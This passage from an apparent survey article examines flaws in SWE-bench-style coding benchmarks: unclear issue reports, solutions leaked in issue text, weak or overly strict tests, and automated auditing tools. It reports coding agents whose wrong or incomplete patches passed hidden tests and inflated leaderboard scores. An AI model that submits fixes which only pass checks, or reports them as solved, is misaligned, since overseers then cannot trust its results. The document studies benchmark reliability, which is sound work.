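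Removing difficult tasks also raises a benchmark score, and the review removed many of them. The reviewers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. SWE-bench Verified has 45 tasks (9%) that would take over an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, count only three that would take more than four hours.

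OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could, so those 45 should be all the long tasks that passed the review. If so, 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

OpenAI anticipated the objection and compared scores within each band of estimated time, averaged over all the programs it had tested. Scores within the bands were higher on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench, most clearly in the two bands under an hour, which contain most of the tasks. If the review had only changed the mix of easy and hard tasks, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they roughly do between SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite, whose makers selected for easier tasks.

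A quick calculation supports this. Suppose GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take over an hour. Its 16% score on the original benchmark would then correspond to 20.6% on the shorter tasks, and it would score 18.7% on a benchmark where shorter tasks make up 91% of the total. The smaller share of long tasks can therefore explain fewer than three of the 17 percentage points that GPT-4o gained.

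The bands are wide, though, with a 20-minute fix in the same band as a 55-minute one, so the review may have removed the harder tasks within each band. In the Zhejiang researchers' data, the average gold patch has 78.2 lines when all three reviewers found the tests inadequate, and 14.2 when all three found them adequate. A few very large patches can distort an average, but this is still a big gap.

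The time estimates are rough. Brand and Denain describe a small trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which engineers completed six tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The four tasks that reviewers had rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to show how far off the estimates generally are, but the trial is a reason not to rely on the time bands to control for difficulty.

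Unfairness and difficulty may be related rather than rival explanations. A developer who changes 80 lines makes more decisions that a hidden test can check than one who changes ten. Larger tasks would then be both harder and more likely to be unfair, so a reviewer who correctly rejected the unfair ones would unintentionally remove many hard tasks.

Overly strict tests seem to lower resolve rates even among tasks of similar difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models look for such tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the models flagged 23% of its tasks despite the earlier human review. The average resolve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the flagged tasks than on the others in every band of estimated time. These are the same imperfect bands, but small differences in difficulty within them could hardly produce a gap of that size.

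The cleanest test would have the same model attempt the same tasks before and after someone adds the missing information, as Austin and colleagues did with MBPP. OpenAI removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so its figures don't allow this comparison. A sentence asking for a deprecation warning and giving its exact text would have been enough to repair the scikit-learn task.

The review seems to have removed mostly unfair tasks, but it also removed most of the long ones. GPT-4o's 33.2% is probably a better measure than 16% of how well it handled short fixes with clear instructions. It is a worse guide to longer work, which the new benchmark barely contains. According to Brand and Denain, the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified change an average of five lines for fixes of under 15 minutes and 14 lines for fixes of up to an hour.

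Brand and Denain also note that the reviewers removed loosely worded issues that a model might have solved with more context. Developers regularly get requests like these and use their experience with a project to work out what the requester wants.

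## Solutions given away in the text and tests that pass wrong fixes, 2024–2025

While OpenAI's reviewers had looked mainly for tasks that were unfairly hard, Reem Aleithan and five colleagues at York University looked later in 2024 for tasks that were too easy. For *SWE-Bench+*, they read patches that had passed the tests and checked whether the model had really solved the problem.

The researchers chose SWE-agent running GPT-4, which was credited with solving 286 of 2,294 tasks (12.47%). They dropped 35 of these because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each of the remaining 251 patches with the gold patch, and the whole group discussed disagreements.

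| Verdict | Patches | Share of the 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution was in the issue report or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Change to different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |

The researchers said low-coverage tests had let through the 78 wrong, incomplete or misplaced fixes (31.08% of the patches). When they excluded these and the 82 patches whose solution was in the text, 91 remained, and the agent's score fell to 3.97%.

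The log check accounts for 1.5 percentage points of this 8.5-point fall, solutions in the text for 3.6 and low-coverage tests for 3.4. One passage of the paper gives the final score as 5.49%, which is the result if the 35 patches dropped at the log check count as correct. The agent may have fixed more than 3.97% of the problems, because that score excludes 82 patches copied from issue reports, and a copied patch may still work. Adding those patches back gives a score of 7.5%.

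The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of one agent's passing patches, not of the whole benchmark. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that issue descriptions explicitly give the solutions to 32.67% of tasks, but that figure represents 82 tasks, or 3.6% of the benchmark. The real share is probably somewhat higher than 3.6%, since the roughly 2,000 tasks that the agent failed were not examined.

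The count of 82 may also include solutions that the agent never saw. The researchers counted solutions in the comments below a report because they believed that models receive these comments, but SWE-bench's own experiments withheld them. If SWE-agent did not see the comments either, solutions in them cannot have helped it. The paper does not count these cases separately.

The same agent had 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. For 37 of them (33.0%), the solution was in the text, almost the same share as on the full benchmark. Another 25 (22.3%) were wrong or incomplete. The 2024 review therefore seems to have done little about solutions in the text, which is unsurprising because OpenAI hadn't asked its reviewers to look for them.

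Comparing patches by eye leads to mistakes, though. Nine patches were counted as failures because they changed different files or functions from the gold patch, but developers can often fix a bug in more than one place. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some of the 177 patches judged correct changed different locations from the developers' fixes.

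One fix that *SWE-Bench+* presents as wrong looks correct. A Django issue asked for a way to go backwards through an `OrderedSet`, a collection that keeps its items in order. According to the paper, the gold patch reverses the whole underlying dictionary, while the model's patch reverses only its keys. But an `OrderedSet` stores its items as dictionary keys, and reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should give the same result.

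The researchers also built a new benchmark from 548 issues posted after the models' training data ended, removing every report that clearly gave away the solution. They still judged about two thirds of the passing patches to be wrong, on average. Noticing what a test does not check is much harder than spotting a solution in an issue report.

### Writing the missing tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for gaps in the tests. They gave GPT-4o the issue report, the existing tests and an outline of the code, and had it choose the file, then the function and finally the lines where a new test would belong. GPT-4o then wrote 61 versions of the additional tests for each task. The researchers ran these against the gold patch and against a submitted patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of them checked whether the original tests were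 inadequate.

One task comes from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The issue report is a request for `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, to handle missing data. In the original test, x and y are missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM removed the missing x values and the missing y values separately, which works in that case. The new test includes a row that lacks only its x value, so the two lists have different lengths and the patch raises an error.

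The method found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with 13 in both. The paper reports 345 wrong patches that the leaderboards had counted as correct, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified.

SWE-bench accepted some wrong patches because the program that reads its test logs misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. When Yu and colleagues fixed the program, the list of required tests changed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. New tests caught 92 of the 169 wrong patches in that set, and only the corrected program exposed the other 77.

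After these corrections, 18 of 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one changed rank. Many of the entries had very close scores, so small corrections were enough to reorder them. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55%, ahead of an agent called devlo at 54.2%. The corrections removed seven tasks from Amazon's total and three from devlo's, leaving both at 53.6%.

### Running a patch against the developers' own

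In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu studied 877 passing patches that three agents produced for SWE-bench Verified. They searched for inputs on which a model's patch and the gold patch behave differently, whereas UTBoost's tests were not aimed at any particular patch.

They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files that the pull request had modified, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in another file failed, apparently because Django's existing decoder could not read the result.

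To find differences that no developer had written a test for, they built a tool called PatchDiff:

1. It traces which functions run during the project's tests and selects up to ten that the tests call directly and that either contain the changed code or lead to it.
2. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. If a test can't tell the patches apart and fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
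4. It runs each successful test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers reviewed a sample of 77 and judged 22 wrong (28.6%) and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

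### Why most of the differences prove nothing

A reviewer needs a standard other than the gold patch to judge a patch wrong, because the gold patch is only one developer's solution. For 11 of the 22 confirmed errors, that standard was the program's earlier behaviour, because the patch broke something that used to work. In sympy, for example, creating a point sometimes failed with an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. One agent's patch skipped the check whenever a certain setting was off, which also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates.

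Three more patches made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and two contained plain coding mistakes, such as a reference to an undefined error type. Only six were wrong because they left out something the issue report asked for.

For new behaviour, the issue report is often the only standard for judging a patch. A matplotlib user reported that saving a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects in files, crashed with an error about the figure's canvas, the object that displays it. An agent fixed the crash by leaving the canvas out, so a reloaded figure has none. With the gold patch, the canvas is still accessible after reloading. The user hadn't specified whether it should be, and the old program couldn't be used to settle the question because it crashed before reaching that point. Wang, Pradel and Liu found no way to decide whether the agent's patch was wrong.

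A vague issue report can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. If the report leaves a detail open and the hidden tests don't check it, a fix that the maintainers would have rejected can pass, and nobody can show from the report that it is wrong. The matplotlib task was specified well enough to be fair, since the agent had the information it needed to pass the tests. Human reviewers had also accepted it for SWE-bench Verified. But a report that is clear enough to work from can still leave many inputs uncovered.

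More reviewers would not necessarily help. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which professional developers gave five independent judgements on each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. These developers did not maintain the projects, so even unanimous agreement would not have shown what the maintainers wanted. Maintainers could settle many of the doubtful cases, and researchers have since asked some of them to judge patches that passed the tests.

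The estimate of how many passing patches are wrong depends heavily on the undecided ones. Wang, Pradel and Liu counted only the confirmed errors in their sample, scaled them up to all 260 differing patches, and added 23 that only the developers' other tests had caught. They estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% and 18 points. Generating more tests would not narrow this range much, because classifying the undecided patches requires a decision about how the program should behave.

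### Whether stricter tests punish legitimate fixes

Boxi Yu, first author of *UTBoost*, later took a more aggressive approach with a different team in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote tests from the issue report, the gold patch and the existing tests, then added more for relevant lines of code that the tests had not yet run. It then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that passed the original tests, and new tests to catch them.

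One of these wrong fixes was for astropy, an astronomy library. According to the issue report, astropy should accept commands in a certain file format in upper or lower case, including the word "NO", which marks missing data. The wrong fix accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the original tests.

The researchers collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.78%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Under the researchers' tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

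However, GPT-5 had access to the gold patch when it wrote these tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TESTJACK* that tests written from the gold patch alone penalise a submission for not reproducing it. This happened in *SWE-ABS*, where Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the gold patch. In the testing tool pytest, for example, a developer fixed a crash and, in the same line of code, limited the displayed value to 42 characters. A generated test enforced this limit, although the issue report doesn't require one.

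Yu and colleagues revised or removed such tests before calculating the results above. When they also excluded all 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, and resolve rates fell by an average of 11.2 percentage points instead of 14.6. The faults the team found therefore can't explain most of the effect.

They may not have found or fully repaired all of them, though. The 53 repaired tasks are 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections. The tests still reject at least one patch for 45 of them, compared with fewer than half of the other tasks. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, but the repaired tests may also still favour the gold patch.

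Nobody has measured how often the new tests reject a correct patch. The paper reports the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with problematic tests, not the share of valid patches rejected. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes and the rest as other errors. They had no category for patches that were correct or impossible to judge, although Wang, Pradel and Liu had classed two thirds of their own sample as impossible to judge.

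Some of the rejections are clearly right. In Sphinx, one agent's patch turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. Others are debatable, including the paper's opening example, which involves a Django request to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches without the conversion fail it. A cautious developer might well include the conversion, but the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, and most passwords are already text.

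*SWE-ABS* rejects a share of patches that falls between the 11% and 31% derived from PatchDiff's sample. This is roughly what one would expect if the *SWE-ABS* tests catch most of the clear errors and also reject some patches that nobody could classify. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies covered different agents.

Even if every rejection were right, 62.2% would not be the leading agent's true score. Adding tests can only reduce the number of passing patches, so it can't restore credit for correct patches that the original benchmark's overly strict tests had rejected.

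## Whether reviewers agree on what is unclear, and whether models can do the review

Reviewers often disagree about whether an issue report is clear. OpenAI's three reviewers all accepted or all rejected the text in about 65% of its 1,699 tasks, and the tests in about 58%. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a paper by Zhejiang researchers, uses only these unanimous cases to build SWE-TQ, a dataset for testing automated reviewers. This left 1,110 tasks for clarity and 981 for tests, which manual cleaning reduced to 1,076 and 833.

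Chance alone would produce most of the reviewers' agreement about the text. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for OpenAI's labels of the text (0.21 in another passage) and 0.41 for its labels of the tests. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and both values are well below the usual minimum of about 0.67. Together with the number of unanimous tasks, they imply that about 19% of the individual labels for the text and 39% of those for the tests were severe. Three reviewers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would all agree on about 54% of the texts and 29% of the tests.

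Oliva and colleagues at Huawei did no better when they applied OpenAI's rubric. Seven researchers labelled 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar dataset, with two people on each task. They spent a week studying OpenAI's labels beforehand and met weekly to discuss disagreements. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the text and from -0.01 to 0.39 for the tests. They agreed most about tests in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, which they had already discussed in depth, and least in the week they reached SQLGlot, which they didn't know well. Some of the disagreement probably comes from unfamiliarity with the code, and the team concluded that large-scale labelling needs developers who contribute to each project.

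Reviewers can also be wrong when they all agree. The Zhejiang researchers removed 148 tasks from the test-quality set, more than a fifth of the roughly 660 whose tests all three reviewers had accepted. They removed them mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the report didn't give. They also removed 34 tasks from the clarity set, most of which had key information behind links. In one matplotlib report, for example, the reporter asks about the parameters `False, 1` but shows the code only in an image.

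Their example of a bad error-message test is doubtful, though. A Django user reported that subcommands crashed on missing arguments instead of printing a readable usage message. The hidden test checks for the text "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'", which Python's standard argument parser prints automatically once the bug is fixed. The reviewers who accepted this test were probably right, and the same may be true of some of the other 148.

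### Giving the rubric to a model

Oliva and colleagues built SPICE to automate the review. To judge clarity, a model reads the issue's title and description and applies a checklist based on the reasons OpenAI's reviewers wrote down, such as missing context or vague language. To judge the tests, it also reads the gold patch, the test files and a compact map of the repository from Aider, an open-source coding assistant. SPICE makes each judgement three times and takes the majority verdict.

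On 110 of OpenAI's tasks, the best models matched the majority of the human reviewers 87.3% of the time on whether the issue text was clear and 68.5% of the time on whether the tests were acceptable. A program that called every report clear would do about as well on the text, at 85% to 89%, because the agreement figures imply that at least two of the three reviewers found the text underspecified in only 11% to 15% of all the tasks. A program that accepted all tests would be right about 62% of the time. These baselines are approximate because the sample of 110 gave more weight to small projects.

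Oliva and colleagues also checked 48 of SPICE's verdicts themselves and agreed with 93.5% on the text and 60% on the tests. They saw SPICE's answer and reasons before giving their own opinion, which probably made them more likely to agree.

SPICE is much cheaper than human labeling. The estimated cost of labeling 1,000 tasks is about $100,000 with people and $5.10 with SPICE. The Zhejiang researchers later ran SPICE with a newer model for about $9 per 1,000 tasks.

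Badertdinov and colleagues tried five sets of instructions for the clarity filter in SWE-rebench V2. They compared the results with OpenAI's human labels, using the most severe of the three labels for each task. Precision is the share of the filter's rejections that match the human label, and recall is the share of underspecified reports that the filter rejects.

| Instructions to the model | Precision | Recall |
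|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the first SWE-rebench | 76% | 22% |
| SPICE's prompt | 59% | 34% |
| OpenAI's rubric, adapted for a model | 75% | 24% |
| The same, with extra advice written by GPT-5.2 | 66% | 40% |
| The rubric, with the gold patch and tests shown | 83% | 10% |

They chose the last version because they cared most about precision, although it misses nine in ten of the reports that OpenAI counted as underspecified. But all three reviewers rejected only about 9% of those reports, so a filter that caught exactly the unanimous cases would do no better. Showing the model the solution cut the share of reports it rejected from about 12% to 5%, perhaps because it already had the answer.

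The paper describes a finished filter in which any one of three models can remove a task, so it is uncertain how far these figures apply to it. But when the paper tested combined models, "consensus" raised precision to 88% and lowered recall to 6%, which suggests that all three models had to reject a task in that test. That rule would remove about 3% of OpenAI's tasks, whereas the finished filter removed 20% of its candidates. Either the new issue reports were much worse, or the finished filter works differently from the tested version.

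### Learning from earlier labels

The Zhejiang researchers thought that fixed rubrics were too general and that human reviewers get better with experience. Their system, ExLabel, starts with an empty collection of lessons and works through human-labelled tasks. It summarises each task, finds the three most relevant lessons and predicts a label. Then it receives the human label and the reasons for it, and writes a lesson about what it understood, what worked and what it got wrong. It can add this lesson to the collection, or revise or delete older ones. When it reviews a new task, it looks up relevant lessons in the same way.

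The Django task django-15869, about deprecating the `length_is` filter, is an example of a lesson helping a model review a test. Human reviewers had rejected the task's test, which checks for an exact warning. A model with a plain prompt treated the test's match with the gold patch as a sign of quality. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code searched the repository, found that other Django tests also check exact warnings, and accepted the test as normal. But a developer can't work out from that convention what this particular warning should say. ExLabel retrieved a lesson about not rejecting reasonable alternative implementations, and gave the same verdict as the reviewers.

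The table compares four methods on the Python part of SWE-TQ, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Method | Underspecified texts caught (of 18) | Clear texts wrongly rejected (of 282) | Inadequate tests caught (of 56) | Adequate tests wrongly rejected (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
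| SPICE | 18 | 81 | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 11 | 7 | 52 | 23 |

In judging clarity, SPICE found all 18 underspecified texts but also rejected 81 clear ones. ExLabel rejected far fewer clear texts but missed seven of the underspecified ones. On the tests, the two differ by only a few tasks, but ExLabel had a much larger lead over SPICE with a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The paper's main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. With three models, ExLabel scored 52 to 65 for clarity and 73 to 79 for tests. On tasks in seven other programming languages, it scored only 25 to 38 for clarity and 35 to 40 for tests. Faulty tasks are rarer in that set, which lowers F1, but the scores are still poor. Across all these settings, ExLabel wrongly rejected an average of 3.3% of clear texts and 15.1% of adequate tests.

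The researchers also used ExLabel to select training data. They took 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench and collected a model's successful attempts at them. ExLabel rejected 3,276 of the tasks, which left 1,087 successful attempts. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, resolved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on these, compared with 54.4% after training on all 2,309 successful attempts and 57.8% with the best of the other filters.

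The paper reports relative gains of 21.7% and 14.5%. These are 11.8 and 8.4 percentage points, which is still large for a model trained on less than half the data. Filtering alone doesn't explain the improvement, since training on the tasks selected with the plain prompt gave a score of 51.0%, lower than with no filter. ExLabel's verdicts therefore seem useful for choosing training tasks, even if some of them are wrong.

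### Inherited mistakes

A model that learns from human labels will also learn the reviewers' mistakes. The Zhejiang researchers tried to prevent this by cleaning the labels, but they looked for only two kinds of error and relied on their own reading of the rubric. They removed accepted tests that they thought demanded an unstated error message, both from the tasks ExLabel learned from and from those they tested it on. This made the labels more consistent about exact messages than OpenAI's reviewers had been, so the rule became easier to learn and to score well on. A system that applied the rule mechanically would also reject Django's subcommand test, where the message comes from Python itself.

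SWE-TQ includes only tasks on which the reviewers fully agreed. This excludes 35% of tasks for the text and 42% for the tests, so ExLabel's scores come from the easier cases. Measuring ExLabel's accuracy on the excluded tasks would require first deciding what the right answers are.

Automated reviewers also disagree with each other. *PAIChecker* (2026) presents a tool for finding mismatches between issues and pull requests, and compares it with SPICE on 644 tasks. SPICE flagged 143 tasks, PAIChecker flagged 281, and 78 were flagged by both. If the two had flagged tasks independently, the overlap would have been about 62. Some disagreement is reasonable because they check for somewhat different faults, but the choice of tool greatly affects which tasks a benchmark keeps.

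### Models that look for broken tasks

Other researchers have models search for specific defects instead of predicting a human label. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and computing environment in one prompt and has a model look for contradictions among them. In one science task, the instructions named one data file while the reference solution read another.

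That task comes from ScienceAgentBench, whose creators confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found. In an audit of 50 biology tasks, 17 of which experts had revised, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems the experts had corrected, for less than $15. The best single model found 13. All five also found that one reference solution excluded two samples, though the task description didn't mention this. The experts had missed the omission, perhaps because they knew why the samples were unsuitable.

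The five models produced 383 findings on those 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, so people still have to sort through them. Tu and colleagues left the study of benchmarks built from issue reports to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about SWE-bench.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covers SWE-bench Verified. Its system, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), runs Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that opens a task's files and can inspect its environment. For each problem it reports, the agent must cite the file that shows the problem, rate its severity and suggest a repair. Across 168 benchmarks in many fields, ABA found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The rate for coding was 14.1%, one of the lowest.

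ABA rated the pylint task with `get_annotation` and the sympy task with `nthroot_mod` as having major problems, without looking up the pull requests or searching the web. Wang and colleagues reviewed 25 of its major findings from SWE-bench Verified and judged 92% correct. In a wider sample from 12 benchmarks, 73% were fully correct and another 18% partly correct. These reviews don't measure how many problems ABA misses. The best evidence for that comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 problems. ABA found 14 of them.

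The 25 findings came from a mode in which ABA also reads records of agents attempting the task. It finds more problems this way than from the task's files alone, which on average let it identify only 53% of the major ones. An auditor that sees an agent fail may too readily attribute the failure to the task, but some faults, such as a service that no longer responds, only appear when someone runs the task.

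### Testing a verdict by running code

Yao and colleagues point out in *TESTJACK* that the verdicts of both BenchGuard and ABA depend on a model's judgement. Aggarwal and Hu found a way to check such judgements by running code. Their two reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, see only the task text and the tests, and flag a task as overly strict only if both agree. Together they caught 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had identified as overly strict, and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 that reviewers and agents had both treated as sound. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 17. All of these tasks were clear cases, so accuracy on doubtful ones is probably lower.

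Aggarwal and Hu then asked Claude to loosen any requirements in the flagged tests that the task text didn't specify. One flagged Django task, for instance, is to stop a date field from crashing on very large numbers, but its test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the user's input also stops the crash, but it fails this test. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass with the gold patch. Of 2,186 agent patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, 61% passed after the change.

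Loosening tests lets more patches pass even if the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also required Claude to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tasks, 29% then passed, and most of these came from five tasks. When Claude was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it changed none of the 79.

This is good evidence that the flagged tests reject many patches over unstated details, but it doesn't show that all those patches are correct. In Aggarwal and Hu's pylint example, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including wrong ones. Claude was also one of the two original reviewers, so its choice of what to loosen is not independent.

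## Adding the missing information: SWE-bench Pro and the risk of saying too much

OpenAI's review discarded tasks with unclear text or unfair tests, including most of the long tasks. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, wanted a benchmark of long tasks, so it had people add the information missing from the original reports. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 1,865 tasks from 41 projects.

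SWE-bench Pro excludes any fix of ten lines or fewer. Its average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and a task may take a professional hours to days. It reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

The tasks fall into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other projects, stay private so that Scale can check later whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones. The last 276 come from 18 commercial codebases that Scale owns or bought from start-ups. Scale publishes scores for these tasks but not the code.

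The open-source projects all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Deng and colleagues expect this to keep the code out of AI companies' training data, but they are guessing how companies will behave. The code is as easy to download as any other open-source code, so it is less well protected than the commercial set.

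### How people completed the tasks

SWE-bench's tasks start from an issue report. Deng and colleagues instead looked for two consecutive versions of a project where the second fixed a bug or added a feature, and came with fail-to-pass tests. This let them use changes that had never had a proper report. For one task, the developer had described the change only as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". SWE-bench Pro's writers expanded this into a full report that an application could not import address books in the newer vCard format. They gave steps to reproduce the fault and added that the importer should ignore any fields it doesn't recognise.

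Every task begins with this rewritten report, the problem statement. To write it, the writers drew on issue discussions, commit messages and pull requests. They then wrote one or two more sections, for which they also used the gold patch and the tests.

The requirements section lists behaviour that the tests check. For instance, if a test checks for an exact log message, the requirements give that message. Requirements are supposed to state what the program should do, not how to write it.

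The interface section gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of classes and functions. Without it, a correct solution that used different names would fail, because Scale uses the developers' tests unchanged.

One task asks for a new feature in Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. When Amazon has no data on a book, the program should look it up in Google Books. The interface section has eight entries, including the functions `fetch_google_book`, `process_google_book` and `stage_from_google_books`. It also describes the class `AmazonLookupWorker`, which processes Amazon identifiers in batches of up to ten.

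The list covers every public function and class that the gold patch created or changed. An agent that reads it no longer has to decide how to divide the work into parts, which is much of designing a feature. This is over-specification, meaning the task text reveals part of the solution the agent was meant to find.

Scale also ran each set of tests three times and removed tests that didn't pass consistently with the gold patch. Human reviewers then read the fail-to-pass tests and dropped any that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description. If no tests remained, they dropped the task.

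### What the scores measure

In the first results on the public set, GPT-5 scored highest at 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 22.7%. At the time, the best models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On the commercial set, Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% and GPT-5 14.9%. Some of the difficulty came from tool use rather than the tasks themselves. In nearly two thirds of the GPT-5 attempts that Deng and colleagues analysed for causes of failure, the model never submitted a patch, almost always because of trouble with its tools.

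Deng and colleagues justify the additions by arguing that solving a problem usually takes a long exchange among users, contributors and maintainers, often with screenshots and links, and that the written record of that exchange is often incomplete. They also compare the requirements to the specifications that engineers routinely follow.

*SWE-bench Pro* says that its scores reflect how well a model implements a fix "after being given significant details", not how well it resolves ambiguity. Among its limitations, it lists that the added text may make tasks too prescriptive and that the tests may still reject some correct solutions. The second problem turned out to be serious, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken despite the added text.

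The paper is inconsistent about how much the additions matter. According to one passage, an agent should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone, but according to another, the requirements and interface provide the details necessary to resolve the issue.

### Taking the added text away

Khatib and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the text from 283 Pro tasks labelled as bug fixes and running two models on them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. According to Vaughan's summary, they tried 17 altered versions of the text, with three runs of each. Without the requirements, Qwen's success rate fell by 64.6 percentage points and Gemma's by 55.4. For these models, at least, the problem statement alone was often not enough to solve the task.

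Both falls start from a score of 100%, presumably because the researchers counted only tasks the model had solved at least once with the full text. This exaggerates the falls, because a model that solved a task once by luck may fail it next time even if the text stays the same. Removing the section headings, which deletes no information, lowered Qwen's score by 30.4 points and Gemma's by 9.6. Removing the requirements lowered both scores much more, so luck and formatting can't explain most of that effect.

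When information was missing, Qwen searched more widely than Gemma and sometimes used up its 50 turns without producing a patch. Gemma chose a plausible interpretation early and based its patch on it, which is risky when the hidden tests accept only one interpretation.

Removing references to files also lowered success, by 39.5 points for Qwen and 28.6 for Gemma. By contrast, *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) reports that telling agents exactly which code to change raised their success only modestly, while reducing the amount of text they had to process. On Pro's bug tasks, agents that knew the location but not the cause of the bug solved 53.8%, and agents that knew the cause but not the location solved 52.9%. Khatib and colleagues' limit of 50 turns may account for some of the difference between the two results, because an agent that could find the file itself with more turns may run out before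 it does.

These experiments establish that the added text helps, which isn't surprising. They don't show how much of it a fair task needs.

### Which names to disclose

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a paper from IBM, addresses this question for one kind of information, the names in the code. The paper calls any text that a benchmark derives from the gold patch or the tests a hint. Models have to guess when there are too few hints, but too many give away the solution. The paper adds that an over-specified benchmark becomes too easy faster, so the field has to replace it sooner.

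The guessing often comes from what Jatin Ganhotra, in an April 2026 blog post, called hidden naming contracts. As *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* summarises it, such a contract exists when the tests require a name that appears in the developers' solution but in neither the issue nor the original repository. Pylint's `get_annotation` is an example. The problem is worst for new features, because the agent can't look up names for code that doesn't exist yet.

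Several benchmarks disclose names to avoid this, but they differ in which names they disclose. FEA-Bench, a set of feature requests, lists everything new that the gold patch defines. Doc2Feat-bench, another such set, lists only new names that occur in both the gold patch and the tests. This rule is stricter, but it still includes names that the patch and the tests merely mention, such as general imports.

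The IBM researchers propose a rule they call DefUse. It selects a new name only if one side defines it and the other side uses it:

(defined in the new code ∩ used in the new tests) ∪ (defined in the new tests ∩ used in the new code)

The first half covers functions like `get_annotation`, which the gold patch defines and the tests import. The second half covers the opposite case, such as a test that builds a settings object with a new field the program has to read.

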